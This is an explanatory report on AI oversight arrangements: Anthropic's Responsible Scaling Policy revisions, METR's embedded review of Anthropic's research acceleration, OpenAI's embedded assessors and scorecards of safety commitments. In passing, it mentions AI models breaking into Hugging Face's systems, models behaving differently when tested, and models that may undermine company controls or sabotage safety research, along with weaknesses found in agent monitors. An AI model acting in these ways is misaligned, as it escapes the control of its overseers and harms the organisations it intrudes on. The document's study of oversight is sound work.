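| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did, and added Risk Reports and public safety goals | Loosened on safeguards, tightened on disclosure | One company's restraint might leave less careful developers in the lead |
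| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more precisely and confirmed that Anthropic could pause at any time | Clarified | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Tightened | To give the trust a formal role |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mostly clarified | To match the danger it was worried about more closely |

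The 2024 revision followed an internal review in which Anthropic found that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Tests in one area were also not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. It responded in part by making the rules more flexible, so it could comply more easily without doing more.

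Version 3.0 made the largest change. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what others did. It now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its public safety goals are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress on them openly.

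The change gave up part of the policy's original purpose. One aim of such policies was to force companies to act urgently, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company that had promised not to train a model without certain protections would have to build them in time or fall behind. A goal that the company can miss and then explain puts less pressure on it.

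In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new reports but noted that these still relied largely on Anthropic's own account. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, they preferred honesty about a company's limits to promises it would not keep. That is a fair defence of changing the text, but it also means that outsiders should not have relied on the earlier promise as heavily as its wording suggested they could.

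### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

The clearest test of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. The version of the policy then in use sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards only if the model was far enough below the policy's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the company had to use the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and do another assessment to check that these were sufficient.

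The model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, according to the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. A written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, so this result did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

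Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models, but it did not claim to have confirmed it. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker standard.

The main new safeguard affecting users was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they appear and block those that could help with such weapons. Researchers with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Anthropic also made its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. For example, it required more than one person to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems.

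Anthropic has not published the total cost of the Opus 4 safeguards, but its earlier research gives an idea. In tests it reported in early 2025, classifiers of this kind increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24 percent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests. The extra refusals were few, but a 24 percent increase in running costs is substantial for a company that sells access to its models. The Opus 4 safeguards may have cost more or less.

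The policy probably contributed to this decision. Anthropic had published its plans for the classifiers and several of the security measures in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, so it probably did not invent the safeguards to make the launch look responsible. The company might still have built them without the policy, because helping someone make a biological weapon would also be disastrous for its business.

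Anthropic's security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered. In version 2.2, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said that the company had quietly weakened its requirements. Few companies can reliably stop a skilled employee who already has access, so the narrower standard may have been more realistic. But Anthropic changed the standard just before its safeguards had to meet it, which gave outsiders little reason to trust that the company would keep its standards when they became inconvenient.

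The decision also did not show whether Anthropic would hold back a model that it wanted to release if the safeguards were not ready. Opus 4 went on sale with the new safeguards, and nothing in the public record suggests that they delayed it.

### What a rewritable policy can bind

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company can block a change, and the trust has no direct vote on one. The trustees could try to persuade the directors they appointed or, as a last resort, replace them. Replacing directors is much slower and more disruptive than refusing to approve an amendment.

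The policy can still constrain Anthropic in other ways. The company has to publish every change, so critics can compare versions and ask why a promise disappeared. Staff can plan their work around the rules and object when executives ignore them. The ASL-3 safeguards also remain in place after the 2026 rewrite, since Anthropic promises to keep them at least as strong. All these effects depend on people being willing to complain and on executives wanting to avoid embarrassment.

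One remaining promise could be very expensive to keep. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But this duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

A waiting period would help, as it would have at Axon. If a weaker version of the policy could take effect only after a month, and only with the trust's approval, Anthropic could still correct mistakes but could not lower a standard days before a launch. The trustees would also have to take responsibility for the change. At present, the policy gives outsiders a good record of Anthropic's decisions about its own rules but little power to enforce them.

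The policy has a better record than the trust on the four conditions for a working arrangement. Anthropic's tests found a possible danger in Opus 4, and the company accepted a real burden in response. The policy has lasted three years, but Anthropic has removed its most demanding promise. Outsiders can read the reports and revisions, but they rely on the company for most of the evidence. The trust has not publicly faced a conflict that would show whether it works.

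| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Anthropic chose the first trustees. Serving trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. They hold no shares. | The chief executive and an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make most of the decisions. |
| What may they see? | Risk Reports, internal feedback and regular briefings on model training, tests and safeguards. | Company experts have access to test results. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports. |
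| What can they stop? | The trust can replace four of seven directors. It can also refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. | The chief executive and the officer can delay development or a release. |
| May they publish? | The trust has no known duty to publish, and its founding agreement was still private in October 2026. It can request a public outside review. | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports but decides what to redact. |
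| Who can change or end the arrangement? | Anthropic has described a way for a large shareholder majority to overrule the trustees, but the current terms are unclear. | The board, after consulting the trust. |
| What did it change in fact? | It brought outside directors onto the board. No public decision about a model is known to have resulted. | It led Anthropic to prepare stricter safeguards, which the company activated for Claude Opus 4. No release is known to have been cancelled. |

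## Outside evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and examine AI systems that the public had never used. These evaluators go in intending to write public reports, whereas Microsoft's reviewers can publish only what the company chooses. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the longest record. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds at a time when Anthropic was telling the public it had not. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

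### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes several weaknesses of this approach. A model can do harm inside a company long before release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. And a model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently.

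METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023. In an early online post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not audited anything and had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". The companies have since given it much more work. By its own account, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to assess risks and investigate incidents at AI companies.

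### Four sets of terms

METR's agreements with AI companies differ in what its staff may see and in how much control the company has over their text.

| Work | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model, with its reasoning visible, for ten working days; 212 benchmark scores; a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the text, which METR then signed off |
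| Review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact any part of the review or veto it |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Internal models, with their reasoning visible, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, or withdraw without public notice |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team sees them | Require the redaction of certain sensitive information, but not veto a report |

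Readers learn the least about the evaluator's own view from the first kind of agreement. METR (2026) drafted its summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic edited it, and both accepted the edited version. METR could have refused to sign, but readers can't tell what it would have written alone.

A veto is more drastic but can leave a published text more trustworthy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review. They said the company had redacted nothing and its comments had led only to minor changes. They also called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. Their disclosure helps readers judge that review, but not whether a company has vetoed others, since vetoed reviews are never published.

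The pilot removed the companies' control over the wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from misaligned AI agents that four developers were using internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public evidence could go into the public report, but METR said they had no editorial control. It also said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A serious gap remained because a company that disliked its private report could withdraw quietly, and readers would not know that the remaining companies were a selected group.

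On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the fourth arrangement, partly to meet a pledge in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's risk analyses, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

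The new terms replaced the old ones gradually. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had again been free to edit the summary. It gave METR's views as of 23 September, based on remote use of the model and some information from the company. METR referred readers to a newer assessment, which covered an early version of the same model and drew on far more internal information.

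### An earlier disagreement

A similar dispute preceded the one in August. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this claim but concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument didn't address the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers, which could also be dangerous. METR accepted the conclusion only because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

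METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review covering the planned changes. It still recommended the first review because that one assessed what Anthropic had originally written. This is good practice, since a company could otherwise correct its mistakes before publication and leave readers with only the favourable verdict. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had not checked whether Anthropic was right to leave some of its internal evidence out of the report.

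### The August report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model could do research tasks had become too easy to measure further progress.

Anthropic also said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a warning threshold.

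Few outsiders could have challenged that statement. METR could because Anthropic had let METR's staff read the private version of the report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to request an outside review of the report but had not used it.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version than in the public one, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

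The public wording was not false, but Anthropic left out that it considered it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. Readers need to know this when an estimate is so close to a threshold, and nobody without access to the private version could have noticed the omission.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to Claude, mostly to analyse the data.

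The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen before and after October 2025:

- The scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
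- When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR weighed these numbers against everything else it had seen, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covered only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

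METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would then have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made the work about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2 divided by 1.2). METR's estimate of overall progress and Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research could therefore both be right. But the threshold applies to overall progress, as long as automation is a plausible cause of the doubling.

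On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cutoff date, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal post that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

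Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The result is more credible because the team had to revise its own view as well as contradict its host's public emphasis.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It left METR's main conclusions about risk alone but took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

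METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right fully. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they could not tell if a company had edited the text without disclosing it.

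Outsiders still can't check the most important reasoning. The public report centres on benchmark scores, which are only the part of the case that METR could publish. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different conclusion. Outsiders can't judge who would be right.

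Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by the METR researcher, had argued against relying on an evaluator's judgement in this way. Cotra accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thought the scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, partly so that they could tell good evaluators from friendly or incompetent ones. She also doubted that evaluators could yet "verify" much about the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims were too vague and the science too young. She considered publishing more evidence more important than issuing verdicts.

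Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive. If the evidence would help competitors speed up their research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decided what to remove. An independent referee could distinguish between these motives by reading the full text and ruling on each disputed passage.

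### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis.

The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision. Anthropic must have known METR's findings before 5 November, because it had reviewed the text for redactions. Once METR had published them, Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep telling the public that the speed-up was below two.

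However, there are at least three other explanations. Anthropic had already considered it plausible in August that it was past the factor of two, and almost four months of further progress had followed the date that report covered. METR also worked largely from Anthropic's own data, so the company could have reached the same conclusion without help. Finally, Anthropic was nine days away from its first day of public trading, and a company about to sell shares to the public has strong legal reasons not to understate an important fact.

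METR's report made the August wording harder to defend, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the report changed the substance or date of the announcement. Drafts of the filing from before and after Anthropic read METR's findings would help settle the question.

It is also unclear how much the admission hurt Anthropic. Rapid progress may worry regulators, but it may also attract investors. Meeting the threshold brings extra duties but does not oblige the company to stop. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down. An evaluator who confirmed that progress was fast therefore supported his argument.

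### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

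Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longer of the two pilots whose length is public. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's means of controlling them or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

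Transluce published more detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They may use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

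OpenAI must approve the individual staff members. It can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This safeguard is useful and takes little effort, though it doesn't force OpenAI to grant access.

The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that Anthropic's published terms lack. Yet unreleased models are a main reason for putting evaluators inside companies, because outsiders have no other way to examine them. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

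OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's in another respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a model's release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to rely on a few executives for information, but the committee will now have at least one detailed account from outside the company.

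METR had tested OpenAI before the November agreement. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, its staff found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had a precedent in banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison holds for where the evaluators sit and what they can learn. METR's staff can question employees, look at internal data and see work in progress, which they could not do by testing a finished model.

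The comparison fails because METR lacks bank examiners' legal powers. American bank examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to inspect a bank's records. The bank can't send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can't give the company orders, and it has no legal right to return if Anthropic withdraws the invitation.

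Secrecy is also a bigger problem for METR than for American bank examiners. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, but the agency that can act on them sees everything. METR relies on the public, who see only what Anthropic doesn't redact. If the strongest evidence of a danger is confidential, METR can say that it exists but can't show it to anyone with authority over the company. Transluce has the right to send an unredacted report to OpenAI's safety committee, which partly solves this problem, although the committee is part of the organisation it oversees.

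A closer equivalent would let evaluators send their full reports to a public authority. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see METR's complete report. Following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, he also suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for whatever else it knows.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" and argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay appeared in mid-September, after Amodei's pledge but before Anthropic published its terms or METR published its assessment.

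Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges compared METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

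Evaluators and companies also have professional ties. METR helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, so it now assesses a company against a type of rule that it promoted. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. These ties exist because the field is small and people who understand the most advanced models have often worked with those who build them, but the ties can still be harmful.

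METR can reply that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt more than one project. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but this would not address friendships or free use of models. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors address some of these concerns with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

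METR's actions are the best evidence against Gyges on this point. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May. In November, two weeks before the company's shares went on sale, it reported that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months earlier. A captured evaluator would probably have accepted the August wording. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to build or release.

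Gyges has a strong point about staffing. The equivalent of two and a half people studied one question for eleven weeks at a company that develops several models at once. Six people now have wider access, and METR has the money to hire more. Still, six people can't follow all of Anthropic's training runs, safeguards and internal uses of AI, so they must choose what to examine and will depend on employees to tell them where to look. Adding evaluators also means more people know the companies' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

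The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, and METR partly conceded it early on when it said that it did not provide meaningful oversight. METR has since gained better access and a firmer right to publish, but both still depend on Anthropic's consent. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could object publicly, which would cause the company some embarrassment. Axon's board did this in 2022, and its protest led to a pause in one project but also ended the board.

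Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The public learned in November that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its published one, and probably would not have learned this from the company alone. METR is better understood as informing people who have power than as replacing them.

METR's work at Anthropic meets the first condition for a working arrangement, since it found flaws in two Risk Reports. The second is unproven because there are competing explanations for the November announcement. It is too early to judge the third because the employee-like access began only in October, though there is no sign that Anthropic has cut it back since METR's report. On the fourth, readers have METR's reasoning and a candid account of the redactions, but not the evidence METR considered most important. OpenAI's assessors have only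 just started.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Anthropic invited METR, which lives on donations and takes no fee but uses the company's models free of charge. | OpenAI chose the four organisations. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff it sends. |
| What may they see? | Internal tools, data and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk team does. | Selected models, tests and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
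| What can they stop? | Nothing. | Nothing themselves. Transluce reports to a committee that can halt a release. |
| May they publish? | Yes, without a veto. Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did so. | Yes, after redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | Anthropic. No known law guarantees METR's access. | The pilots end after fixed periods, and any extension needs OpenAI's agreement. |
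| What did it change in fact? | It revealed that the August report had understated the acceleration. Its part in the announcement of 10 November is unknown. | No results yet. |

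## Published safety promises and the laws that now back them

METR could correct one of Anthropic's public statements because it had read the company's private report. Most outsiders see only what a company publishes, so they can check little more than whether the company made a promise and later offered evidence of keeping it. Two groups of researchers have checked this systematically, and campaigners have accused Google and OpenAI of breaking specific promises.

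Until 2026, a company that broke a published safety promise in the United States risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53 then made it illegal for the largest developers to ignore their own published safety policies. In the law's first eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating it, but no penalty is publicly known.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

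In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores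 and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI first at 83 percent and Apple last at 13 percent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. But 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and eight on rewarding outsiders who report faults. The paper's abstract gives the average for protecting weights as 17 percent, while its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the 17 percent figure fits the individual scores the paper reports.

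A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores also mean very little. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies without systems that generate them got the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

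The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it and what they would not have done otherwise.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. When the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated these frameworks in December 2025, twelve companies had published one and six other signatories had not.

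In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then weighted the results. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

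The scores were very low. Anthropic had the highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop such practices. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would still have scored only 54 percent, but that is three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying each other.

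The evaluation found board-level oversight of risk at only three companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent on this criterion because a board or board committee could overrule management. The third, Anthropic, scored only 25 percent because its board received safety reports and approved policy changes but had no designated risk committee. Anthropic has since described such a committee in its share prospectus. None of the twelve frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

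Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The rankings are similar, but the scores are far apart because the studies asked different questions. Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence that a company had done roughly what it promised. Stelling and colleagues compared the promises themselves with practice in other dangerous industries. Both studies relied on what companies had written, so their agreement is better evidence of which companies document their safety work well than of which are safe.

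### Good documents and good conduct

OpenAI's high score for board oversight shows the limits of scoring companies only on their written frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets a board committee review management's decisions and lets the board reverse them, but no public record shows that the board has ever reversed one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits.

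Conversely, a company with careful engineers and a vague policy will score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

Scores also depend on the criteria chosen. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Readers can check the published reasoning behind each score for favouritism, but an evaluator should preferably not grade a document it helped write.

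Scores are most useful for finding gaps that a company can't easily explain away, such as the lack of any promise not to interfere with evaluators. To check whether a company kept a particular promise, outsiders need to compare the promise's wording with what the company did on known dates.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. At the Seoul summit, it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

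TIME later reconstructed the dates. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the product launched fully. But Google had already given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and added a 17-page document with details of specific tests on 28 April. In that document, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google also mentioned outside testers there but did not name them.

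In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name all outside testers and give the dates of their work.

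Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release. Google also named three of the other testers, including Apollo Research.

Google's defence is more plausible on timing than on testing. The Seoul promise left both the timetable and the definition of deployment open to dispute, so the lawmakers had to ask for them. Even so, "experimental" is a poor description of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and a safety report is most useful before they start using it. Google had also promised to explain who was involved in outside testing, yet for five months it did not say whether the British government's institute had taken part. The institute also got access too late to warn anyone before the release.

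The complaint produced information that Google had withheld, but too late to affect the release. TIME reported that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had still published none for Grok 4. PauseAI's British director said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Two complaints under California's law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to write and publish their own framework for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their framework and may not mislead the public about whether they do. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose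 what the rules are".

The Midas Project made its first accusation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high". At that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and its experts' judgement indicated that the model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

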